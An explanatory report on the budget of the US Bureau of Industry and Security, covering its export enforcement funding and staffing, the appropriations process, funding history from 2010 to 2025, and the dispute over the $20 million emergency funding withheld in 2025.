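# The budget and special agents of the US Bureau of Industry and Security

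## What the bureau does and how its budget works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the US Department of Commerce that controls exports of civilian goods with military uses. It writes the rules on what companies may send abroad and to whom, decides on export license applications, and investigates violations. The bureau is small, with $191.0 million and 585 authorized jobs in fiscal 2024. Those totals cover all its work, including a good deal that has nothing to do with exports.

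A controlled item is a good, program or technology subject to export restrictions. Whether a shipment of a controlled item needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the buyer's intended use. The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations. They cover more than shipments out of the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2025 President's Budget Request* lists, among the transactions bureau staff must police, re-exports of American goods from one foreign country to another, transfers within a foreign country, certain goods made abroad, and know-how passed on electronically or by word of mouth. The bureau also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and other parties that exporters generally need a license to supply.

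The controlled items include the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence. According to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), the bureau is central to enforcing controls that some people see as crucial to keeping those chips from China. One common way to evade such controls is diversion, in which a buyer in a country allowed to receive the goods sends them on to a country that is not. Jeffrey Kessler heads the bureau as under secretary of commerce. His testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), describes the indictment of three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers containing advanced chips through Southeast Asia. It also cites a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over the illegal transshipment of chipmaking equipment.

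One of those cases was criminal and the other civil. After an indictment, the Department of Justice prosecutes the case in court, where a judge can impose prison and a criminal fine. In a civil case, such as the Applied Materials one, BIS can impose an administrative penalty, which is a fine it sets itself, and can also bar the offender from exporting.

The bureau's special agents are criminal investigators in its Office of Export Enforcement. They work from nine field offices, a few smaller ones, and desks inside the offices of the FBI and other agencies. The Office of Enforcement Analysis gives them leads from public records and intelligence, and advises colleagues on license applications. It also manages the Export Control Officers, bureau officials posted abroad who check whether exported goods are where they should be. They make some visits before the bureau grants a license, to find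 out whether the buyer is genuine, and others after delivery. The bureau counted 1,509 of these "end-use checks" in fiscal 2023. Special agents on short deployments overseas also carry out some of the checks.

### One account, three activities

Congress funds all of this through one account, Operations and Administration. The appropriations law gives the account a single sum, which budget documents divide among three "activities". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* lists the split for fiscal 2024, rounded here.

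| Activity | Fiscal 2024 funding | Positions | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management and Policy Coordination | $30.9 million | 120 | Leadership, internal management, reviews of foreign communications technology |
| Export Administration | $74.2 million | 218 | Export rules and licenses, tariff investigations, studies of the defense industry |
| Export Enforcement | $86.0 million | 247 | Investigations, analysis, checks abroad, antiboycott rules |
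| Total | $191.0 million | 585 | |

Enforcement had 45 percent of the budget. The bureau has to divide its attention among chip smuggling, a fair amount of other enforcement work, and the work in the other two rows of the table.

Management and Policy Coordination is partly overhead, but it also includes the program on information and communications technology and services (ICTS). A 2019 executive order lets the Secretary of Commerce prohibit or put conditions on transactions in such technology when a foreign adversary controls the supplier. This is close to the reverse of export control, because the concern is what enters the United States. The program's largest product so far is a rule on connected cars, which bans foreign-adversary software in US passenger vehicles from model year 2027 and foreign-adversary connected hardware from model year 2030. Kessler told the committee in July 2026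 that the office was concentrating on that rule and that he expected its workload to stay steady.

Export Administration decides on licenses, and it also runs the investigations that lie behind many of the recent tariffs. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the President restrict imports of a product if the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security. In fiscal 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security had such investigations under way on cars, copper, critical minerals, heavy trucks, timber, pharmaceuticals, semiconductors and commercial aircraft, and it was administering the steel and aluminum tariffs besides. The activity's other duties include:

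- surveys of defense suppliers
- the system that lets the government put its own orders first in a factory's queue
- security reviews of foreign investment
- declarations and inspections under arms treaties

For fiscal 2027 the administration wants another $20 million for the Section 232 program, compared with $11.7 million for engineers and technical experts to support enforcement.

Enforcement also depends on part of Export Administration. Before prosecutors can charge anyone with exporting without a license, an engineer has to determine that the item needed one, and may later have to explain this to a court. The Bureau of Industry and Security had 33 technical staff making these determinations in 2025, for about 150 criminal investigators. Hiring more agents without more engineers would presumably lengthen the queue for determinations.

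Export Enforcement's budget has no separate line for chips. The people who enforce the chip controls also handle cases about Russia, Iran, weapons programs and firearms. The 67 criminal convictions the bureau counted in fiscal 2023 included cases about aircraft parts for Iran, machine tools for Russia and guns for various countries. Export Enforcement also has a small office that enforces the antiboycott rules, which restrict American companies from joining foreign boycotts such as the Arab League's boycott of Israel. The budget therefore doesn't show how much the bureau spends on enforcing the chip controls. Not counting the engineers, the amount is at most $86.0 million, and probably well below that.

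### What Export Enforcement's money buys

The bureau's fiscal 2025 submission has a table of what Export Enforcement spent in fiscal 2023, by type of expense. In condensed form it comes to this:

| Expense | Fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|
| Pay | $28.6 million |
| Benefits | $14.4 million |
| Goods and services from other federal bodies | $20.3 million |
| Services from contractors | $9.7 million |
| Supplies and materials | $5.0 million |
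| Rent to the government's property agency | $3.9 million |
| Travel | $1.9 million |
| Everything else | $3.9 million |
| Total | $87.8 million |

Pay and benefits were about $43 million, or 49 percent. This covers the analysts, the officers abroad and the office staff as well as the special agents. Benefits were half of pay, compared with about 35 percent in Export Administration. Much of the gap is probably because federal criminal investigators have more expensive pensions than most civil servants.

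The table does not break down the $20.3 million for other federal bodies, but much of it is likely to be the bureau's contribution to the Commerce Department's Working Capital Fund. The department's *DM FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) describes this as a revolving fund that provides central services to the department's bureaus, with a budget of $262 million. BIS has limited control over how much it is charged. For fiscal 2025, it calculated that it needed $18.2 million more to continue its existing programs, and half of that, $9.1 million, was for a higher charge from the fund. The bureau's budget can therefore grow by several percent without funding any more investigators.

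Export Enforcement had the equivalent of 203 full-time employees for the year. Pay and benefits averaged about $212,000 per employee, or about $432,000 with all costs included. The cost of one more hire could be quite different, since rent and department charges don't rise in proportion to the number of staff.

### From request to law

The US government's fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. Each year's budget starts with the request, the amount the President asks Congress to provide. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, assembles the request from the departments' proposals. The fiscal 2027 request came out on 3 April 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Enforcement Gets Funding Boost in President's Proposed Budget*. The request includes proposed legal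 wording for every account, and the wording for BIS would give it $450 million (White House, 2026). The bureau also sends Congress a longer document justifying its part of the request, and the tables above come from two of these documents.

Congress then holds hearings. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued for the money before a House appropriations subcommittee on 23 April. Kessler's July testimony was to the Foreign Affairs Committee, which works on export-control legislation but does not write the spending bills.

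In both the House and the Senate, one subcommittee of the Appropriations Committee drafts the bill for Commerce, Justice, Science and related agencies. The full committee then amends the draft and reports it to the chamber. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) gives a total of $82.6 billion for the fiscal 2026 bill, of which BIS's share was under 0.3 percent. The bill also funds the FBI, NASA and the federal prisons, so BIS competes with them for money when the subcommittees have to stay within a total.

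The House and Senate often start from different numbers. For fiscal 2026, the Senate committee approved $211 million for BIS in July 2025, and the House committee approved $303 million that September. Negotiators then agreed on a single bill with $235 million for BIS, which the President signed on 23 January 2026. The amount in the signed law is called the enacted level. The law gives only one sum for the whole account, so Congress puts more detailed directions in an explanatory statement. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) gives that statement formal effect on how agencies allocate the funds.

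Congress can designate part of an enacted level as emergency spending, which exempts that part from the legal limits on annual spending and lets appropriators give one agency more without cutting another. Congress designated $20 million of the $191.0 million for fiscal 2024 as emergency spending, although the money went into the same account as the rest. The bureau proposed dropping the designation in its fiscal 2026 request.

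### When the law is late

By 23 January 2026, fiscal 2026 was almost four months old. Congress often fails to pass a full-year funding law before the fiscal year starts. It usually then passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, normally at the previous year's rate, until a full-year law passes. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* calls a period with neither law a funding gap. Fiscal 2026 opened with one that lasted 42 days. That October, the law firm Thompson Hine (2025) told clients that the lack of funding had "significantly curtailed" export licensing. A continuing resolution then funded the bureau from mid-November to January.

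Sometimes Congress never passes the full-year law. In March 2025 it passed a continuing resolution for the rest of fiscal 2025, which kept most accounts in the Commerce bill, including BIS's, at their fiscal 2024 levels.

Fiscal 2027 also began under a stopgap, a continuing resolution that the President signed on 2 September 2026 and that runs to 11 December. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that it holds most programs at fiscal 2026 levels and bars agencies from starting projects or activities that had no funding that year. The resolution makes some exceptions, known as anomalies, including for the 2030 census and the FBI's preparations for the 2028 Olympics, but GovCon Wire mentions none for BIS. Without one, the bureau is running at a rate of $235 million a year, or about $46 million for the 72 days to 11 December, while a request for nearly twice the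 annual amount is pending in Congress. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, judged on 30 November that another continuing resolution was the most likely next step. One Republican appropriator expected that one to last until February or March.

This makes it harder for an agency to grow. A manager who expects a larger budget but can spend only at last year's rate can't safely hire permanent staff, and if the full-year law passes in March, half the fiscal year's hiring time is already gone.

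### Release and spending

After Congress enacts a funding level, the bureau still can't use the money until OMB releases it through a process called apportionment. OMB approves how much of an appropriation an agency may use, by quarter or by purpose, and the agency may not commit more than that. Stopgap funding is also subject to apportionment. The draft continuing resolution that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) produced in July expressly preserved the laws that govern it. The White House therefore influences the bureau's funding twice, first when it writes the request and again after Congress has decided.

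The bureau then "obligates" the money, meaning it commits to pay, by hiring someone or signing a contract. The cash may leave the Treasury months later. Most appropriations last one fiscal year, after which the agency cannot make new commitments with whatever is left. An appropriation lasts longer only if the law expressly provides for it. Money with no time limit is usually described as "to remain available until expended". About 40 percent of BIS's funding is of this kind, both in fiscal 2024 ($76 million of $191.0 million) and in the request for fiscal 2027 ($180 million of $450 million). This lets the bureau carry a delayed hiring round or a long computer contract over into the next year.

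This is also why spending and funding for the same year rarely match. In fiscal 2023, Export Enforcement had a budget of $85.8 million but obligated $87.8 million. It also had $0.9 million from earlier years and about $3.5 million recovered from old commitments that cost less than planned. It carried $1.9 million forward and let $0.5 million expire.

### Positions and full-time equivalents

Budget documents count staff in positions and in full-time equivalents (FTEs). A position is a job that an agency is authorized to fill, whether or not anyone holds it. FTEs measure staff actually at work, and one FTE is one full-time job worked for a whole year. Someone who joins on 1 April, halfway through the fiscal year, fills one position but adds half an FTE that year.

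The gap between positions and FTEs can be wide. In fiscal 2023, BIS had 585 positions and 415 FTEs. Export Enforcement had 247 positions and 203 FTEs. Management and Policy Coordination had 120 positions but only 21 FTEs, and it carried $5.4 million unspent into the following year. This may be because the bureau was still building up its ICTS program.

Some published FTE figures are also planned rather than actual. The bureau's fiscal 2026 submission lists 556 FTEs for fiscal 2024, but the previous year's submission listed the same number as an estimate, with the same breakdown by activity, so the bureau probably hadn't updated it. The White House gives an actual figure of 497 for fiscal 2025.

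For fiscal 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for 226 more positions in Export Enforcement, 193 of them for special agents. It expected the 226 positions to add 176 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in the first year, because recruits would arrive month by month.

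## Funding from 2010 to 2025 and the Biden administration's requests

Congress gave BIS $100.3 million for fiscal 2010 and $191.0 million for fiscal 2025, an increase of 90 percent, or 29 percent after inflation. Most of the real growth came in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and Congress then froze the bureau's funding at the 2023 level.

The table below is in millions of dollars. The enacted levels from fiscal 2016 on come from the Congressional Research Service, and the other figures come from budget documents of the bureau, the Commerce Department and the White House. The fourth column converts each enacted level into 2025 dollars using the average consumer price index for all urban consumers (CPI-U) for the calendar year in which the fiscal year ends. Dashes mark missing figures.

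| Fiscal year | Request | Enacted level | Enacted level in 2025 dollars | Export Enforcement (share of enacted level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | – | 100.3 | 148 | – |
| 2011 | 113.1 | 100.3 | 144 | 40.2 (40%) |
| 2012 | 111.2 | 101.0 | 142 | 40.1 (40%) |
| 2013 | 102.3 | 93.6 | 129 | 34.9 (37%) |
| 2014 | 112 | 101.5 | 138 | 39.6 (39%) |
| 2015 | 110.5 | 102.5 | 139 | 40.0 (39%) |
| 2016 | 115.1 | 112.5 | 151 | 47.9 (43%) |
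| 2017 | – | 112.5 | 148 | 47.9 (43%) |
| 2018 | 113.5 | 113.5 | 145 | – |
| 2019 | – | 118.1 | 149 | – |
| 2020 | – | 127.7 | 159 | – |
| 2021 | – | 133.0 | 158 | – |
| 2022 | – | 163.1 | 179 | – |
| 2023 | – | 191.0 | 202 | 85.8 (45%) |
| 2024 | – | 191.0 | 196 | 86.0 (45%) |
| 2025 | 223.4 | 191.0 | 191 | – |

The 2011 level is the annual rate under a stopgap law, and the 2013 level is what remained after automatic cuts. The 2025 level includes $20 million of emergency money that the White House withheld.

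About $48 million of the $91 million increase only kept up with prices. The other $43 million, or 47 percent of the increase, was real growth. This result depends a good deal on the starting year. Congress had just given the bureau a large increase for fiscal 2010, from $83.7 million the year before, according to the Department of Commerce's *FY 2011 Budget in Brief*. Real growth was 52 percent measured from fiscal 2009 and 27 percent measured from fiscal 2016.

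### Little growth before 2019

Adjusted for inflation, the bureau's funding in fiscal 2019 was almost exactly the same as in fiscal 2010. The Obama administration requested more than Congress provided in every year from fiscal 2011 to 2016, usually by $8 million to $13 million, so the White House was not the main obstacle to higher funding, at least in the first half of the period.

Most of the increase requested for fiscal 2012 was for enforcement. A commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction had recommended putting more of the bureau's special agents in the field. The Department of Commerce's *FY 2012 Budget in Brief* describes a plan to spend $10.4 million on this and on more analysts, and to open offices in Arizona, Georgia, Ohio and Oregon. Congress kept the bureau's funding at about $101 million. The bureau's *Fiscal Year 2015 President's Submission* lists ten regional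 offices, none of them in those states.

The Budget Control Act of 2011 required automatic across-the-board cuts, known as sequestration, if a joint committee of Congress failed to agree on a plan to reduce the deficit. The committee failed to agree, and President Obama ordered the cuts on 1 March 2013, five months into the fiscal year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*, the full-year funding law he signed later that month also cut most accounts in the Commerce bill by 1.877 percent, and OMB then cut another 0.2 percent to stay within the spending limits.

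BIS ended up with $93.6 million, $7.4 million less than in fiscal 2012. If the law started from the 2012 level, the two smaller reductions account for about $2.1 million of the difference and sequestration for the other $5.3 million.

Export Enforcement's funding fell by 13 percent, while the bureau's total fell by 7 percent. The difference came from the administration's request rather than from sequestration, since each of the bureau's three activities received about 91.5 percent of what had been requested for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2013 President's Submission* proposed cutting $1.9 million from Export Enforcement and adding $3.6 million to Export Administration, which was rewriting the control lists.

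That rewriting was the administration's Export Control Reform Initiative. It moved tens of thousands of items, mostly parts and components, from the State Department's list of military goods to the Commerce Department's more flexible list. Exporters had to learn new rules, and the bureau could no longer afford to travel to explain them. Eric Hirschhorn, who then headed the bureau, said in FreightWaves' *Sequester cuts hamper outreach on export reform* that because of the cuts it had severely reduced its travel budget and would rely on webinars, teleconferences and seminars around Washington.

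The reform also brought the bureau more work. The bureau's *Fiscal Year 2018 President Submission* reports 25,581 license applications for calendar 2013 and 32,811 for fiscal 2016, an increase of 28 percent. Over roughly the same period, the bureau's staff fell from 376 full-time equivalents to 360.

Congress returned the bureau to its earlier level for fiscal 2014, although the Office of Management and Budget's *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2014* had included $112 million. The administration asked for 28 more positions in Export Enforcement for fiscal 2015 but did not get them, and it asked for 28 again for fiscal 2016. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2016 President's Submission* put their cost at $8.3 million, including $2.6 million for more Export Control Officers. Congress provided most of the money, and Export Enforcement grew from $40.0 million and 171 positions to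 $47.9 million and 199 positions.

The extra staff were not in place that year. Export Enforcement had 161 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2016, eight fewer than in fiscal 2014. Hiring may have lagged behind the funding.

The first Trump administration requested nearly the same total for fiscal 2018 but divided it differently. It proposed spending $3.8 million on 19 new special agents and cutting about $4.5 million elsewhere, including $2.7 million from Export Administration and $1.5 million from other parts of enforcement. Congress enacted the $113.5 million requested.

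### New duties and the war in Ukraine

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave export controls a lasting legal basis. The previous statute had expired in 2001, and presidents had kept the regulations in force with emergency powers ever since. The act also gave the bureau the job of identifying "emerging and foundational" technologies that are essential to national security, so that it could control them before they spread. Separately, the bureau took over export licensing for many firearms from the State Department and did more work on exports that foreign governments could use to violate human rights.

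The Bureau of Industry and Security's funding rose from $113.5 million in fiscal 2018 to $133.0 million in fiscal 2021, an increase of 17 percent, or 9 percent after inflation. In its fiscal 2025 submission, the bureau wrote that resources for its national security programs had grown by more than 50 percent since 2012. Consumer prices rose by about 37 percent between 2012 and 2024, so most of a 50 percent increase would be inflation.

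The larger change followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The United States imposed broad new export controls on Russia, and Congress passed a supplemental appropriation, which is money on top of the regular annual bill. BIS's share paid for 26 positions for one year. The bureau's total funding for fiscal 2022 rose by $30.1 million to $163.1 million, and the supplemental was probably a large part of the increase.

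One-year funding is a problem for an agency that needs trained investigators and analysts, because their work lasts longer than the funding. Congress largely fixed this in fiscal 2023, when the regular budget made 24 of the 26 positions permanent. Some of the increase to $191.0 million therefore paid for existing staff. Even so, the bureau's funding had grown 28 percent in real terms in two years, after growing only 7 percent in the previous eleven.

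Budget documents for fiscal 2016 and 2023 show where the growth went.

| Activity | Funding, 2016 | Funding, 2023 | Positions, 2016 | Positions, 2023 | FTEs, 2016 | FTEs, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management and Policy Coordination | $6.0 million | $30.9 million | 15 | 120 | 11 | 21 |
| Export Administration | $58.6 million | $74.4 million | 219 | 218 | 188 | 191 |
| Export Enforcement | $47.9 million | $85.8 million | 199 | 247 | 161 | 203 |
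| Total | $112.5 million | $191.0 million | 433 | 585 | 360 | 415 |

Export Enforcement received nearly half of the additional money but only 48 of the 152 additional positions. Management and Policy Coordination received 105, presumably most of them for the program on foreign communications technology, which did not exist in 2016. But the bureau had filled few of those positions by 2023. It gained 55 full-time equivalents in total, 42 of them in enforcement.

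Enforcement staff grew by 26 percent over these seven years, while the enforcement budget grew by 41 percent in real terms. Spending per full-time equivalent rose from about $292,000 to about $432,000, an increase of 17 percent after inflation. Estimates of the bureau's capacity based on its budget alone will therefore overstate its growth.

Export Administration's staffing hardly changed, despite the new duties of the 2018 act. It had one fewer position and three more full-time equivalents in 2023 than in 2016.

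### The request for fiscal 2025

The Biden administration's last request for BIS was for $223.4 million and 611 positions, 17 percent more money and 4 percent more positions than the fiscal 2023 level. The bureau used fiscal 2023 as the baseline because a stopgap law was still funding it for fiscal 2024 at the time.

| Step | Funding | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Existing level | $191.0 million | 585 |
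| Higher costs of existing programs | +$18.2 million | 0 |
| Cuts to existing programs | –$18.2 million | 0 |
| Work under the executive order on AI | +$8.9 million | +10 |
| International export control policy | +$8.0 million | +8 |
| Main enforcement increase | +$8.0 million | +6 |
| Data and analysis on technology and trade | +$4.0 million | 0 |
| Computer systems | +$3.5 million | +2 |
| Request | $223.4 million | 611 |

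The second and third steps cancel out to the nearest thousand dollars, almost certainly by design. The bureau or OMB seems to have decided that existing programs would get no net increase and then looked for savings to match. Half of the savings, $9.0 million, came from a planned secure facility and contract support for the communications technology program. Another $3.9 million came from studies of the defense industry, and $5.3 million from computer and telecommunications contracts across the bureau.

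Existing programs therefore had to cover their own rising costs, which left the whole $32.4 million increase for new work. Little of it was for investigations. According to the request's executive summary, the $8.0 million for enforcement would maintain Export Control Officers in Finland and Taiwan and add others for Central and South America. Such posts are valuable for the chip controls, but they are expensive, at $1.3 million per added position in this request, and they don't add investigators in the United States.

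The work under the AI executive order was larger in both money and jobs, and it had little to do with chip smuggling. Executive Order 14110 (2023) required the Commerce Department to collect information on AI development. Under one part of the order, companies that rent out computing power over the internet would have to report to the bureau when a foreign customer used it to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

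Total funding for Export Enforcement would have risen from $86.0 million to $100.6 million. Just over half of the increase, $7.5 million, would have covered higher costs. The rest was the money for officers abroad and $1.7 million for computer systems, minus $2.6 million in cuts to computer and telecommunications contracts. Export Enforcement would have had 254 positions instead of 247. Even if Congress had granted the full request, the bureau's capacity to investigate would have changed very little.

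In the administration's defense, it wrote the request when budgets were generally tight, and a 17 percent increase is large for a federal agency. The bureau also had many vacancies to fill before it needed new positions. The administration described its approach as adding capabilities "while simultaneously finding efficiencies", and it did not propose a much larger enforcement force.

### What a flat budget costs

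Congress provided the bureau with $191.0 million in each of fiscal years 2023, 2024 and 2025. Adjusted for consumer price inflation, the 2025 funding was worth $11 million, or about 5 percent, less than the 2023 funding.

The bureau's own estimate is much higher. It put the increase in costs for fiscal 2025 alone at $18.2 million, or 9.5 percent of the budget. The same calculation in earlier submissions gave 1.1 percent for fiscal 2015, 3.7 percent for fiscal 2016 and 1.5 percent for fiscal 2018. Half of the 2025 figure was a higher charge from the department's Working Capital Fund. Another $5.4 million was to cover a full year's pay for staff whom the bureau had budgeted for only part of a year. The remaining $3.7 million was ordinary growth in costs, made up of $3.0 million for pay raises and $1.1 million for rent, less small savings elsewhere.

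The bureau has to pay the raises, the rent and, in practice, the department's charge. A single change in benefit rules can also raise its costs. For fiscal 2016, the government raised agencies' pension contributions for law enforcement staff from 26.3 to 30.1 percent of salary, which cost the bureau $544,000. The bureau has more choice about the $5.4 million, which is the cost of reaching the staffing level Congress had already approved. If its budget is flat, it can avoid this cost by leaving jobs empty.

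Something similar happened on a smaller scale ten years earlier. For fiscal 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security planned to absorb $834,000 of inflation by waiting to replace people who left and watching its spending on travel and training.

Export Enforcement's higher costs for fiscal 2025 were $7.5 million, enough to employ about 35 people at the fiscal 2023 average of about $212,000 in pay and benefits. The bureau would probably have cut contracts and travel before staff, so 35 is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

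The bureau's staff grew during the freeze, from 415 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2023 to 497 in fiscal 2025, as it filled positions that Congress had funded earlier. It was still 88 full-time equivalents short of its 585 positions. It could afford this growth partly because it started fiscal 2024 with $10.3 million left over. That year it committed $200.3 million, against $191.0 million in new funding, and ended with $1.1 million, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's fiscal 2026 submission. Export Enforcement committed $90.9 million against a budget of $86.0 million. The freeze therefore had little effect in its first year but was much harder to manage in its second, when the savings were gone and the bureau had to pay the larger staff from the same $191.0 million.

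### Why Congress did not raise the level

In its fiscal 2025 submission, the Biden administration reported "significant increases in investigative leads and cases", which it attributed to the wider range of goods under BIS's control. It did not call the bureau's funding inadequate, but agencies seldom do so in a document that has to defend the President's request. The Trump administration was blunter about the funding it had inherited. In its first submission for the bureau, it wrote that with its much larger request BIS would "finally have the resources necessary" to do its job.

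Congress wrote the fiscal 2024 bill under legal limits on annual spending, and BIS did well compared with other agencies in the bill. The Congressional Research Service's historical table has eleven lines for parts of the Commerce Department, and BIS's is the only one that did not fall between fiscal 2023 and 2024. Funding fell 7 percent for the Census Bureau, 14 percent for the National Institute of Standards and Technology and, outside the department, 6 percent for the FBI. Some of these declines probably reflect one-time funding in 2023, but appropriators who wanted to give BIS more would still have had to take it from agencies whose funding was already falling.

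At the end of fiscal 2023, the bureau had $10.3 million in uncommitted funds, and its full-time equivalents for the year had been 170 below its authorized positions. These figures also gave appropriators a reason to ask why the bureau needed more money before it had used what it had. It needed the money because recruiting takes time and the new staff would cost more in later years, but that is a hard argument to win in a year of cuts.

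Congress funded BIS for fiscal 2025 through a full-year continuing resolution rather than making a new decision about the bureau's budget. That law increased only two accounts in the Commerce bill, one for the Justice Department's information technology and one for holding federal prisoners. It also kept the emergency designation on $20 million of the bureau's funding, which BIS could spend only if the President agreed to the designation.

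## The $20 million withheld in 2025

President Trump did not agree to the designation. On 24 March 2025, nine days after he signed the full-year continuing resolution, he accepted most of the emergency money in the law and refused the rest, including the bureau's $20 million. That left BIS with $171.0 million for a fiscal year that was nearly half over. The refusal grew out of a dispute about spending caps that Congress had set in 2023, and seems to have had little to do with export controls.

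### How ordinary funding got an emergency label

The Fiscal Responsibility Act of June 2023 suspended the limit on federal borrowing and capped annual spending for fiscal 2024 and 2025, with one cap for defense and another for everything else. The nondefense cap for fiscal 2024 was $703.65 billion. If Congress exceeds a cap, the President must order sequestration, the kind of across-the-board cut that affected the bureau in 2013.

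An emergency designation avoids this by raising the cap. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions to the Fiscal Responsibility Act's Discretionary Spending Limits* (2025), Congress and the President can exempt any spending they agree on, because the rules don't limit the total or define an emergency. Congress must designate a specific amount in each account, and the President must then designate it too.

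The White House and House Republican leaders had in fact planned to spend more than the caps allowed. Alongside the act they made a side agreement, which does not appear in the law, for another $69 billion of nondefense funding in fiscal 2024. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and House Speaker Mike Johnson announced a revised version on 7 January 2024. The Center for American Progress' *The Schumer-Johnson Budget Deal, Explained*, from a left-leaning think tank, breaks down how the revised agreement would fit the $69 billion under the cap:

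- $53.7 billion from offsetting cuts, some of them only on paper
- $12.5 billion from labeling regular funding as emergency funding
- $2.8 billion from using OMB's estimate of certain housing receipts instead of the Congressional Budget Office's

The bureau's $20 million came under the second item. The think tank called these designations "phony".

The fiscal 2024 appropriation took the $20 million from the bureau's funding for activities in the "revised nonsecurity category", the legal term for nondefense spending. According to the bureau, $117.4 million of its 2024 funding was in the defense category, which leaves $73.6 million in nondefense money. The designation covered 27 percent of that nondefense money, which included about $31 million for Export Enforcement and $39 million for Export Administration. The appropriation did not tie the $20 million to any particular program or to an emergency.

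In March 2024 President Biden designated all the emergency funding in the law, and BIS got the full $191 million.

### The decision of 24 March

The full-year continuing resolution for fiscal 2025 kept most of the previous year's emergency funding, for a net total of $12.4 billion. In a memorandum to the President, OMB director Russell Vought recommended designating 16 appropriations as emergency requirements and leaving out the other 11, and Trump did so the same day. The White House's *Presidential Designation of Funding as an Emergency Requirement* (2025) lists the 16, which include rental assistance, NASA's exploration program and salaries at the Drug Enforcement Administration, but no Commerce Department account.

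The next day, Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Appropriations Committee, published the amounts refused. Her office's *Senator Murray Statement on Trump's Sweeping New Illegal Cuts* gives a total of $2.934 billion, including $20 million for BIS, or 10.5 percent of its budget. The department's other losses were $100 million for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, $50 million for the International Trade Administration and $30 million for the Economic Development Administration.

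Trump told Congress in a message that he was withholding the 11 appropriations because they came from a "side deal with the Democrats to evade the spending caps" and because he did not agree that they were for emergency needs. Both points are largely fair for the bureau's $20 million, which was meant for the agency's regular work and was labeled emergency funding to get around a cap.

But much of the money he accepted was also for ordinary spending, such as rental assistance and the salaries of drug agents, and Murray's office traces the emergency funding in general, including the accepted part, to the 2023 agreement. OMB must have chosen between accounts some other way. The Spokesman-Review's *Patty Murray and Republican counterpart Susan Collins object to Trump withholding funds* reports that the refused money was mostly for causes the administration already opposed, such as disaster assistance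 abroad and aid to refugees. About three-quarters of the total was for humanitarian aid, aid to Europe and Eurasia, foreign military financing and the State Department's work against international crime.

BIS does not fit this pattern well. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had just called the bureau the "intellectual front line" against China, and in May the administration asked Congress for a much larger BIS budget, without the emergency wording. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could See 10.5% Funding Cut in FY 2025, Senator Says* (2025) reports that House Republicans had resisted increases because they wanted the bureau to tighten its controls first, but neither Trump nor Vought gave this as a reason. OMB may simply have refused all of the Commerce Department's emergency money together, but the documents offer too little evidence to treat this as more than a possibility.

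### Could the President accept only part?

The legal dispute is over one sentence in the fiscal 2024 appropriations laws, which the 2025 law carried forward. It makes each emergency amount available "only if the President subsequently so designates all such amounts". Murray and Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, wrote to Vought on 27 March that the President can therefore designate all of the amounts or none (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2025). They compared picking among them to a line-item veto, the power to strike single items from a spending law, which the President does not have. They said Congress had used such language for decades, and administrations of both parties, including Trump's first, had read it as all or none. They also said that if the administration objected to some of the designations, it could have asked for an exception,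 called an anomaly, before the continuing resolution passed, as it had on other issues.

Representative Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, made the same argument. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* quotes her reminding Vought that he had "correctly implemented this provision" as OMB director in Trump's first term.

The appropriators have the better reading of the text, and Vought's memorandum does not answer their argument. It describes the funding as "contingent upon the President subsequently so designating such amounts", which leaves out the word "all" and so implies that each amount depends only on its own designation. A defender of OMB could point out that the sentence in the law begins with "each amount" and that Congress itself has to designate emergency funding account by account. "All such amounts" might then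 mean only that the President can't accept part of the sum for one account. This reading is possible but strained. In February 2025, before the dispute began, the Congressional Research Service had described the usual language as requiring the President to designate all such amounts or none.

Winning the argument would not necessarily have helped BIS, though. If the President must designate everything or nothing, his partial designation didn't release even the $9.5 billion he had designated, including about $8 billion in housing assistance. Collins and Murray raised this problem themselves. BIS would have received its $20 million only if Trump had then designated the full $12.4 billion, and a ruling against him could have stopped rental aid in the meantime. That may have made members of Congress less eager to press the argument.

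The condition also makes this case different from an ordinary refusal to spend. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 bars the executive branch from withholding appropriated money for policy reasons, with narrow exceptions that require notice to Congress. Government Executive (2025) reported that Trump and Vought have repeatedly called the act unconstitutional. They did not need that argument here because, under their interpretation, the $20 million had never become available.

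No court appears to have ruled on the partial designation, and neither does the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress and investigates violations of the 1974 act. Decisions on other funds give only a rough idea of how a case might have gone:

- GAO found that the Energy Department broke the act by delaying money for energy improvements at schools.
- On 13 August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 in a foreign aid case that only GAO could sue over withheld funds, according to Roll Call's *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* (2025).
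- In September the Supreme Court let the administration withhold $4 billion in foreign aid. States Newsroom's *Supreme Court allows Trump to cancel $4B in foreign aid* (2025) notes that the order was not a final decision on the merits.

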